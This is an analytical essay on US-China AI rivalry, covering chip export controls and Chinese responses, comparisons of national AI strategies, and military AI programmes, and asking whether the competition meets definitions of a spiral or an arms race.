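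The other weakness is in the older history. In the 1980s the United States sold China artillery equipment, torpedoes and radar because it wanted a stronger China to counter the Soviet Union. American officials did not then care whether a buyer was civilian. Uncertainty about buyers began to matter only after the crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters in 1989 and the end of the Soviet Union had made China a possible opponent. Kot recognizes that hostility might explain both the doubts about Chinese firms and the controls. The most likely explanation is that American officials came to see China as a rival for many reasons, and then restricted the whole country instead of selected companies because of military-civil fusion.

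American and Chinese leaders described the controls very differently. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Washington was not seeking to separate the two economies, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that it did not want to stifle China's modernization. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Allen, who had by then worked at the Joint AI Center, wrote that the rule was meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", a description closer to Xi's than to Yellen's.

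The rule had a modest effect in its first years. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and that Nvidia, the main American supplier, designed slightly weaker ones that complied with the rule. When the department closed that gap in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a system to limit sales to most of the world, so that chips would not reach China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May. That spring it also restricted Nvidia's newest chip for China, then allowed it again in the summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, for 25 per cent.

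### Measures that look Chinese

Some critics think Washington has also started to copy its rival. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, a commentary from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, compares the Trump administration's plan to unify federal data with Beijing's efforts since 2014 to pool records on citizens and companies. According to the commentary, the Chinese results were mixed and included corruption and distrust.

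The two policies are alike, but it is harder to show that one inspired the other. The White House justified its March 2025 order on sharing data between agencies as a way to find waste and fraud. American politicians had often said, as Hurd did in 2020, that China's advantage in AI came from data it collected without regard for civil liberties. Cheng's research casts doubt on that belief, because it finds that Chinese governments face legal limits on sharing data with AI companies and that the companies often prefer data from other sources. If Americans were copying China, they were copying a practice that Chinese companies had not relied on much.

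The government's share of Nvidia's revenue from China, and the stake of about 10 per cent it took in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, look more like Chinese practice. But Washington bargained with companies one at a time, and no official has cited China as the model.

### China's answer

Beijing responded to the chip controls partly by hindering American companies and partly by trying to do without those companies. The table lists its main steps alongside the American ones.

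| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Lists Huawei | Announces its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies |
| October 2022 to July 2023 | Restricts advanced chips and equipment | Complains to the World Trade Organization; bars Micron's memory chips from key infrastructure; requires licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
| October 2023 to May 2024 | Tightens the limits | Starts a third state chip fund, of about $47 billion |
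| December 2024 | Lists 140 more organizations and adds controls | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| September to October 2025 | Extends restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones | Announces sweeping controls on rare earths, which most electronics need |
| November 2025 | Suspends the September rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |

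In a spiral, each side must respond to the other. China's responses are easy to show for the later dates, because Beijing acted within a day in one case and within two weeks in another. The American response is less direct. Washington tightened the controls because China kept making progress, not because China had restricted gallium. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many Americans had thought possible under the restrictions, and members of Congress cited it when they demanded stricter ones. Huawei had needed a Chinese chip because the United States had cut it off from foreign ones. American restrictions thus helped produce the progress that led to further restrictions.

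China wanted its own chips before the United States imposed chip export controls. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014. In October 2018, six months after an American ban had nearly ruined the telecommunications company ZTE, Xi told the Politburo that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", as CNAS reported. The controls made the effort more urgent and better funded, and gave Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

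The US-China exchange over chips from October 2022 to October 2025 meets the definition of a spiral, although some of China's escalation was due to earlier plans.

 

The wider competition in AI does not meet the definition of an arms race on this evidence. The Joint AI Center was small, federal research budgets grew slowly, and the large increase in American AI spending came from companies competing with each other after ChatGPT. China loosened its rules in 2023 partly because of ChatGPT and partly because its economy was weak.

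The exchange over chips also stopped escalating, which the spiral model does not predict. Within weeks of China's rare earth controls, Washington suspended its latest rule, and it then agreed to allow sales of better chips to China. American manufacturers needed the minerals, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales. In Richardson's terms, the burden of continuing had become too great.

China has not eased its push for self-reliance in return. The Cipher Brief reported in mid-2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was steering the companies towards Chinese suppliers. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found that the 2026 five-year plan still aims to work around American controls. The plan calls for a national network that would send computing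 work to underused data centres, to get more out of the chips China already has. Washington had changed its rules on AI chip exports to China at least four times in 2025, so a Chinese planner would have been unwise to rely on the latest version.

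## Do national AI strategies grow alike?

Nearly one hundred states, including the United States and China, have written a national AI strategy. If fear of a rival makes strategies alike, rivals' strategies should resemble each other more than those of states that aren't rivals. Several research teams have compared strategies in the past two years, and their results allow a rough test of this prediction.

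The fullest count, by Faveri and Bhasin (2026) in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found published strategies in 49 countries at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025. Another 30 governments were preparing one. The count includes only documents that deal solely with AI and cover a whole country. Other definitions give lower totals. Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026) puts the number at more than 70, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted a little over 30 at the end of 2020.

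Most lists of national AI strategies begin with Canada, which announced its strategy in March 2017, four months before China. Some scholars start with the American research plan of October 2016. Canada had no rival to answer and mainly wanted to keep its AI researchers. Finland followed later in 2017. Rich countries with strong technology sectors wrote most of the early strategies, but by 2024 more than half of the new ones came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

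### What the texts have in common

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 of the national strategies, leaving out those they could not obtain or read in English, and marked by hand which goals, methods and principles each contained. Support for research appears in 71 and the ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59. Far fewer strategies list human rights (23) or national security (15) as goals, and fewer than 30 provide for public consultation.

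The two researchers conclude that the strategies have converged, especially since 2020. Their numbers better fit the reading that the strategies were already alike on research and ethics and had little room to converge further. Only three strategies lack support for research, so even if all three were among the 26 published from 2017 to 2019, at least 23 of those 26 already had it. The equivalent figure for ethics is at least 20 of 26. The categories are also broad, and an AI strategy that did not mention research would be unusual.

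Agreement on ethics is shallower than the total suggests, since fewer than 35 strategies mention human dignity or diversity and inclusion. Governments can also use the same words in their strategies but pass different laws. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) describes American, Chinese and European AI rules as diverging, and attributes this to the stories each society tells about its identity and the proper role of government.

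In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu sorted their texts with a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. It then describes each document as a mixture of topics, so a strategy might be mostly about industry with a little about health. Because the result depends on how many topics the researcher asks for, they ran thousands of versions and merged the results into 18 topics. Their texts came from 53 countries, the European Union and six bodies in or close to the United Nations.

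A topic covering government programmes, the labour market and public trust was prominent in the EU's documents and in those of 30 countries, most of them European. Spain and several Latin American countries shared another topic, and Japan and South Korea shared a third. Canada, China and the United States each had a topic that no other country shared. China's dealt largely with theory and unmanned equipment, while the American one dealt largely with benchmarks and test facilities.

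Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, reached a different result for China and the United States. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, growth, public services and climate, and sorted the countries into four groups. China fell into a group with India, Japan, Singapore, Argentina, Peru, Estonia, Greece and Lithuania. The United States shared a group with Britain and Australia but also with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. They found no bloc of countries following a Chinese model.

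The results differ largely because a topic model picks up vocabulary. Chinese and American planners use different names for institutions and programmes even when they want the same thing, and translation adds to the difference. Antoine and Chalmers scored priorities regardless of wording, but they had to put every country into one of only four groups. The choice of document matters too. They used the American plan of 2025 and say that Washington's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the United States differently.

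### Four causes of similarity

None of these methods can show why two texts are alike. A government may have copied a rival, learned from a country where a policy worked, filled in a template from an international body, or faced the same technology as everyone else. Each cause would leave different evidence.

| Cause | Whose plans would be alike | When | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a rival | The two rivals', in ways that other plans are not | After the rival publishes | Odd phrases or mistakes carried over; internal papers that cite the rival |
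| Learning from success | Those of the learner and any country with good results, friendly or not | After the results are known | Study visits and evaluations; failed measures left out |
| A shared template | Members of the same organization | Soon after its guidance or deadline | The same headings, even where they suit the country badly |
| The same technology | Everyone's, including states that ignore each other | Soon after a breakthrough | The same subjects in different words, with different institutions |

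The evidence for templates is the strongest. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a plan that required member states to have AI strategies by mid-2019 (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026, *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*). Many members missed the deadline, but its influence shows in when strategies were published. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read, 18 appeared in 2019, compared with five the year before and nine the year after. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also published a report in 2019 that set out what AI strategies should cover. That June the leaders of the G20, including those of the United States, China and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Rival governments could therefore write similar passages on ethics without having read each other's strategies.

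African strategies match the African Union's more closely than European ones match the EU's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's strategy as a blueprint. That may be true of Kenya, which published its strategy in 2025. But Mauritius and Rwanda had strategies before the African Union adopted its own in July 2024, so if there was any borrowing, the African Union must have borrowed from them.

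Governments learn from each other's successes. Countries across the developing world have imitated India Stack, India's public system for identity and payments, and they can see that it works. It is much harder to see whether an AI strategy works. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) checked a proposed set of indicators for Brazil's strategy against foreign strategies and found only nine countries that used indicators or planned to define some. A government that borrows from a strategy without measured results is relying on that strategy's reputation.

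The shared technology explains why so many governments wrote about the same subjects in the same decade, and perhaps why the number of new strategies in the sample doubled from six in 2023 to 12 in 2024, after ChatGPT's release. It does not explain the 2019 peak, when there was no comparable breakthrough.

Talk of a race is poor evidence that a government was copying a rival. Bucher and colleagues studied 22 European strategies and sat in on three committees that were drafting one. They found that drafters deliberately used emotional language, setting fear of falling behind against hope, to create urgency. Small European states with no military rival in AI wrote this way too. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) treats Chinese policy as imitation by a late industrializer, but shared subjects alone cannot prove imitation, just as they cannot for the American and Chinese plans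 of 2016 and 2017.

### Russia

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China released its AI plan, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Foreigners often quoted the line without the rest of his answer, in which he said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its AI knowledge as it shared its nuclear technology.

Russia had no national AI strategy at the time. Putin approved one in October 2019, after the state-controlled bank Sberbank led the drafting. Its goals were a better quality of life, national security, and a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. Apart from national security, most governments shared these goals. The strategy also made technological sovereignty a principle, meaning enough self-sufficiency to rely mainly on Russian products.

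The revisions have moved further in that direction. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Putin said that foreign dominance of this kind of technology in Russia was unacceptable and promised a more ambitious strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. The new strategy was to focus on language models, where American companies were ahead. Werner's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024) reported that he signed a 40-page decree amending the strategy early in 2024. In April 2026 he set up a committee to develop AI strategy. At the same Kremlin meeting he demanded models that Russians could build and train without foreign software libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026).

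On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the strategy again, extending its horizon from 2030 to 2036. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (Luan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, lists his four demands for Russian models. Officials are to digitize large amounts of reliable data to train them. Every mobile operating system used in Russia must offer a page where users choose an AI model, with Russian ones among the options. The government is to create conditions that speed up adoption and so attract investment, and to use AI more widely in research. Putin also wanted private money for data centres and legal limits on what AI agents may do without human control.

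Russian officials had an example of their own for the page for choosing a model, because Russia's competition authority got Google to offer a choice of search engine on Android phones in 2017. The page may therefore not have been borrowed from an opponent, though it resembles the choice of web browser that EU rules have required since 2024.

Rivalry and the common technology probably both shaped the revisions. Governments everywhere turned to language models after ChatGPT, so Russia would very likely have done so without a quarrel with the West. Rivalry better explains Russia's insistence on domestic models, especially after Western governments restricted chip sales to the country in 2022. Yet sovereignty was already a goal in Russia's 2019 strategy, and depending less on other countries has since become a common aim among states friendly to Washington too. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed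 AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018.

Putin's speeches show that he blames Western dominance for the need to act, but they are much weaker evidence of what Russia has spent or built. At the November conference, six actors and seven humanoid robots from a Sberbank-led project danced for Putin and the other guests.

### India's yardsticks

Few governments have much reason to name another country as their model in a document meant to show leadership. India came close in June 2018, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy. It reviewed the plans of the United States, France, Japan, China and Britain, and cited forecasts that AI would account for 26 per cent of China's economy in 2030 and 10 per cent of Britain's. The strategy used China as a benchmark in the same sentence as Britain, a friendly country, even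 though Indian and Chinese troops had faced each other for ten weeks the summer before at Doklam, on the border between China and Bhutan.

NITI Aayog did not propose to copy either of them. It chose five fields in which India had pressing needs: health care, farming, education, cities and transport. It also hoped India would develop uses of AI for other developing countries. The foreign figures gave it a reason to hurry, much as American plans had for China's State Council.

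Antoine and Chalmers grouped India with China, but also with Estonia and Argentina. In the topic model, India shared a topic with the World Bank, Mauritius and Uganda. India's plan therefore looks more like that of a developing country concerned with growth and public services than a copy of its rival's. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes India, South Korea and Singapore as swing states that selectively align with the big powers' approaches and try to mediate between them, which is hard to do while imitating one side.

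Learning from partners is easier to trace. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a report by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, examines four leading countries, including France and Singapore, to find lessons for the Netherlands. It praises Singapore as a model of what a state can do with limited resources, and advises the Dutch to start from their own interests instead of simply copying other countries' strategies.

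### Are rivals more alike?

The table lists some pairs of rivals and partners, and shows whether the two countries share a topic in Singh and colleagues' model and whether they are in the same group in Antoine and Chalmers's study.

| Pair | Relationship | Shared topic | Shared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Rivals | No | No |
| India and China | Rivals | No | Yes |
| Japan and China | Rivals | No | Yes |
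| Russia and Ukraine | At war | Yes | Not reported |
| United States and Britain | Partners | No | Yes |
| Japan and South Korea | Partners | Yes | No |
| France and Germany | Partners | Yes | Yes |

The seven hand-picked pairs show no sign that rivals' strategies are more alike than partners', though they cannot settle the question. Russia and Ukraine share a topic that includes digitization, certification and medium-term planning with Slovenia, Serbia, Greece and five others. Singh and colleagues think the Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian texts are alike because they lack the concern for democratic processes found in the EU and the United States. But Belgium and Spain, both in the EU, also share the topic, which makes that explanation doubtful. Ukraine is unlikely to have modelled its strategy on Russia's, and shared administrative habits seem a better explanation.

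Membership of the same organization or region predicts similarity between strategies better than hostility does. The United States and China are the partial exception. In the Project Syndicate article, Singh describes both as mainly concerned with global dominance, research and scientific expertise, although their texts share no topic. The similarity in ambition is his interpretation, as the model did not measure ambition.

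The samples may also miss the documents in which rivals have the most reason to copy each other. Faveri and Bhasin excluded single-sector plans, such as the Canadian armed forces' AI strategy, and national security was a goal in only a fifth of the strategies they read.

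## Military AI programmes in the United States and China

The armed forces of the United States and China name each other as rivals much more openly than the two governments did in their first national AI strategies. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a yearly report required by Congress, states that the Chinese military measures its ideas and capabilities against the "strong enemy", the United States. American defence strategies call China the "pacing" threat, the one against which the United States measures itself.

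China can read American military strategy more easily than the United States can read China's. The Pentagon publishes many of its strategies, at least in summary. China's Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, keeps its top-level military strategy secret. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), the Chinese military has also issued no official guidance on how it would fight a war centred on AI. American analysts therefore work from journal articles, speeches and purchasing notices.

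### Command networks

For about twenty years Chinese officers have described modern war as systems confrontation, a contest between two networks of sensors, command posts, weapons and supplies. They propose to win it by system destruction warfare, which means striking the enemy's communications, sensors and command systems to paralyse its forces without having to destroy them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the Pentagon regards this as probably China's main theory of war. Chinese theorists developed it largely by studying the American campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, in which aircraft attacked radars and command posts early on. Soviet theorists had also based a theory on American practice, but the Chinese intended to use theirs against American forces.

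Joint all-domain command and control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors of each armed service to the weapons of all the others, with AI helping to sort the data. For example, an Air Force aircraft might find a ship and pass the target straight to an Army missile battery. The Air Force began work on an early version in about 2016. The Pentagon extended the idea to all the services in 2019 and published a summary of its strategy in March 2022. Officials justified the plan partly as a response to Chinese and Russian missiles and jamming, which threatened American command posts and communications.

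Chinese military writers began to discuss multi-domain precision warfare in 2021, as a new "core operational concept". In the Pentagon's account, Chinese commanders would draw on data from every service, use AI to process it quickly, and concentrate their power on weak points in the American system. The network closely resembles JADC2, while the attack on weak points comes from system destruction warfare. China could have copied JADC2, since the dates fit and Chinese officers followed American programmes closely, but any military with more sensors than its staff can watch would want something similar. China was also already rebuilding its joint doctrine, and in November 2020 it issued the first new version since 1999. The design was probably copied in part, but the concept is plainly meant to counter the American system.

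China has reorganized its military around the same idea. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and divided its work among separate forces for information, cyberspace and space. Xi Jinping told the new Information Support Force that it was critical to bringing network-centred warfare into joint operations. Americans were using the phrase "network-centric warfare" in the late 1990s.

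### Intelligentized warfare and the Pentagon's AI strategies

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization (the use of networks and data) and intelligentization (the use of AI). Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization in October 2017, three years after US defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset strategy. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through technological innovation.

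The Pentagon's first AI strategy, written in 2018, warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI. Chinese writers had already cited the third offset to justify their own programme, so this is the clearest case in the military documents of the two countries responding to each other. But the plans were broad enough that either military might have adopted them anyway.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy in a memo. He described military AI as a race that speed would decide, and told the department to make the newest commercial models available to its staff within 30 days of their release. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. Many Chinese military writers, by contrast, have worried in print about fielding AI that nobody can trust.

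### Drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Unlike the offset strategies, Replicator relied on the United States fielding large numbers of its own systems. Its budget was about $500 million a year. By the deadline in August 2025 the Pentagon had received only hundreds of systems, and it moved the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

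On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each armed service is to set up its own part of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Setting up a new unified command requires a law, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not act.

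The approved mission of the new US command for autonomous warfare is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying weapons that cost more than one's own. The mission statement does not mention China. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes a domestic aim of fixing a purchasing system that has not kept pace with technology. The other likely reason for the command is the war in Ukraine, where the US and Chinese militaries have both watched cheap drones destroy expensive equipment. The Pentagon found that China was rapidly adding what it had learned about autonomous systems to its units and training.

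The table pairs each idea with the earlier one that it most plausibly answers.

| Earlier | Later | Did the later side name the earlier one? | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| American air campaigns, 1991 and 1999 | Chinese systems confrontation | Yes, in military studies | Copies the method for use against the United States |
| Third offset, 2014 | Intelligentized warfare, 2017 | Yes, in articles | Same technology, with the aim of overtaking |
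| Intelligentized warfare, 2017 | Pentagon AI strategy, 2018 | It named China's investments | A counter, in general terms |
| JADC2, 2019 | Multi-domain precision warfare, 2021 | Not in any official text made public | Similar network, aimed at American weak points |
| China's ships and missiles | Replicator, 2023 | Yes | A counter |
| Drones in Ukraine | Autonomous Warfare Command, 2026 | No rival named in the mission | Probably a lesson from a third country's war |

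### What Chinese military writers say

For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published from 2016 to 2020. The writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment. CSET compared their fears to the Cold War missile gap and found that they often used the supposed American lead to argue for faster Chinese research.

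CSET could only compare the Chinese claims with public reports, and had no equivalent of the satellite photographs that settled the missile gap. Some American programmes are secret, so a few of the claims that looked exaggerated may have been closer to the truth.

These writers worried most about American systems that might overwhelm China's air defences, penetrate its command networks or leave it too little time to respond. One example was a long-range anti-ship missile that uses AI to find its target. CSET advised American leaders to think carefully before building AI that could track the trucks that carry Chinese missiles. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early.

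Bresnick told Lawfare that he began the next study because people in American policy circles kept saying China cared less than the United States about the risks of AI, and their reasons never satisfied him. He read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the Chinese military wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

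Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. They also described Chinese problems that an outsider would have struggled to discover. Some of the navy's data was still on paper, according to experts at the Dalian Naval Academy, and the services found it hard to share their data. China has not fought a war for more than forty years, so engineers lack combat data to train weapons, and exercises are a poor substitute. The vice-chairman of an industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the standard of the best foreign ones. Others complained about slow data links and weak testing standards.

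Bresnick's reading of Chinese writers on military AI contradicts the belief that China is indifferent to risk. The writers doubted that commanders could understand or control AI systems, and some feared that faulty ones would kill civilians or their own troops. Most of those he cites thought that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing and make escalation harder to control, but they still favoured building the weapons.

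Bresnick acknowledged that the articles were limited as evidence. Censors remove some views, and authors avoid criticizing the military directly, so he treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. This seems reasonable, although it could mistake an engineer's request for funds for an admission of failure. In a later RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers and found some of the same caution. The writers wanted AI to speed up each step between finding a target and hitting it, but many decision-makers were starting to recognize that this might create new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

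### What the Chinese military asks for

Purchasing notices are better evidence of the Chinese military's plans than articles are, because the military expects someone to deliver what it asks for. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and studied those concerned with command, intelligence and targeting. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict unrest abroad from news and social media, or to make and detect deepfakes.

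The Chinese military wanted software to help officers make decisions, partly because it regards its officer corps as weak. American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems of this kind are better known than Chinese ones. But a military that buys such software to support good officers may use it differently from one that hopes it will make up for poor ones. An American who assumed that both militaries wanted it for the same reason would be mirror imaging, and might underestimate how far Chinese officers would defer to it in a crisis.

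Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The sample excludes anything secret, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld its citations. The finished equipment may never have reached a unit. However, at a parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

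Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that some Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. CSET found signs that the Chinese military was seeking American-designed chips, and concluded that looser export controls would help it. CSET also recommended stronger American defences against Chinese sensors and faster American purchasing. It thus used a Chinese request for help in finding American ships to argue for more American spending, just as Chinese writers had used American programmes to argue for more Chinese spending.

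### How the Pentagon reads China

The Pentagon's 2025 report and the articles that Bresnick read describe several of the same Chinese weaknesses but give quite different impressions of China's attitude to escalation.

| Subject | Chinese writers, 2020–2022 | Pentagon analysts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | No recent combat data for training AI | Lack of combat experience will hamper cyber operations |
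| Cooperation between services | Difficulty sharing data | Strikes by several services will probably be hard to coordinate |
| Finding and assessing targets | Sensors and data fusion lag behind | Judging damage fast enough to strike again will probably be hard |
| Escalation | AI could make it harder to control | Growing confidence and comfort with it |

Bresnick and the Pentagon may differ over escalation because they read different texts. Bresnick read specialists writing about a technology they knew to be unreliable, while the Pentagon used authoritative works on strategy, mostly from after 2022, whose writers had reasons to sound resolute. Both could describe the same military accurately, but an American officer who had read only the Pentagon's report would be surprised by the specialists' concerns about reliability.

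The Pentagon's analysts also noticed that Chinese planners were responding to American documents. Chinese researchers had argued that China's military strategy should respond to the 2022 National Defense Strategy and the 2023 National Military Strategy, and their writing showed "significant anxiety" about American competition. The analysts said that China sees its nuclear build-up as a way for the weak to offset the advantages of the strong. Americans explain their own offset strategies in a similar way.

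The department described this anxiety but did not ask how much of the Chinese programme the anxiety explained. It criticized Beijing for blaming American policy on American domestic troubles without any "self-reflection" about its own actions, but did not apply the same test to Washington. In the preface, the department assured China that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" it. On the next page, it warned that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), a summary by a hawkish Washington think tank, opened by describing the Chinese military as "ever-more sophisticated".

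*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, looks more closely at the Chinese military's weaknesses. It draws on the experience of officers from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. One chapter covers how to exploit the weaknesses, and Chinese planners will presumably read it as a list of problems to fix.

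### Is it an arms race?

The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as simultaneous abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states of roughly comparable strength, caused by competition between them and not by domestic politics. He considered real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year normal, and said that in arms races spending grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by as much as 25. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used this definition to argue that military AI was not an arms race. Like the scholars in Hatz's review, he pointed out that AI is not a particular weapon, but his main evidence was spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

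This use of the figures is flawed because Wallace's test concerns growth, which a budget share in a single year does not show. AI spending alone could also hardly raise growth enough to pass the test. If a $700 billion budget were growing at 4.5 per cent, AI spending would have to rise by another $38.5 billion in one year, from $5 billion to nearly $44 billion, to bring growth up to 10 per cent. Two militaries could each double a $5 billion AI budget every year for three years without reaching that figure.

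American plans have since come close to that scale. In its 2026 request the Pentagon listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that had taken over Replicator, as part of a defence request of about $1.5 trillion, roughly 50 per cent more than the previous year's. Nearly all the group's money depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. These sums are requests and cover drones as well as software, so they do not form a single series with the 2020 estimate. Even so, critics can no longer dismiss the arms race label on the grounds that the sums are trivial.

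Scharre's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. China's spending has not accelerated to match. Its announced defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. According to the Pentagon, the budget has nearly doubled since 2013, an average rise of about 6 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) reports that Chinese spending rose by 110 per cent from 2008 to 2022, or about 5.4 per cent a year, while American spending fell by 14 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year. China's spending grew steadily while the United States cut back, much as the Soviet Union's did in Wohlstetter's account.

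China's official budget leaves out some military spending, and outside estimates are higher. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. If that is right, the two countries are comparable in strength, as Wallace's definition requires. But one year's total does not show how fast spending was growing, and outsiders do not know how much of it went to AI. The American increase for 2027 also had domestic causes, such as support for shipyards and a planned missile shield over the United States. By Wallace's definition, the two countries were not yet in an arms race at the end of 2026, but American spending could meet his threshold for growth if Congress approves most of the request.

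Scharre thought the more serious dangers did not depend on budgets. If one side's machines make decisions faster, the other may automate its own decisions to keep up, until events move too quickly for either government to control. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem with high-speed trading and introduced rules that halt trading when prices jump, but no regulator can halt a war. Fear of falling behind could also lead a military to skip tests. This can happen even without a race. Under pressure to meet a schedule, the developers of the American V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Hegseth's instruction to prefer speed over perfect alignment is the kind of decision Scharre feared, though a written policy does not prove that anyone has skipped a test.

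### Three explanations

Shkurti Özdemir, a researcher at the Turkish think tank SETA, tested the rivalry against three models from the British scholar Barry Buzan: action-reaction, domestic structure and technological imperative. These correspond to the competing explanations in the older cases, which were response to a rival, domestic interests and shared technology. An analyst tests the action-reaction model by examining the size and speed of each response and whether each side knows it is responding.

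Buzan also distinguished an arms race from two milder conditions. States may maintain the existing military balance as technology improves, or they may enter an "arms competition", in which they respond to each other but without the intensity that could lead to war. Shkurti Özdemir concluded that the United States and China were in an arms competition, driven mainly by technology but also by foreign threats and domestic interests.

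Technology explains why the two militaries, and many others, took up AI at the same time. It does not explain why Hicks wanted thousands of drones for the Pacific or why Chinese officers wanted to find American submarines. The action-reaction model explains those choices better, and the domestic model fits Pentagon purchasing reform. Buzan treated technology as the setting in which the other two models operate, so calling it the main cause departs from his framework by treating it as an alternative to them. Shkurti Özdemir's use of the label "arms race" depends more on the likelihood of war than on spending. By that standard, a crisis over Taiwan could turn the competition into an arms race without any change in AI.

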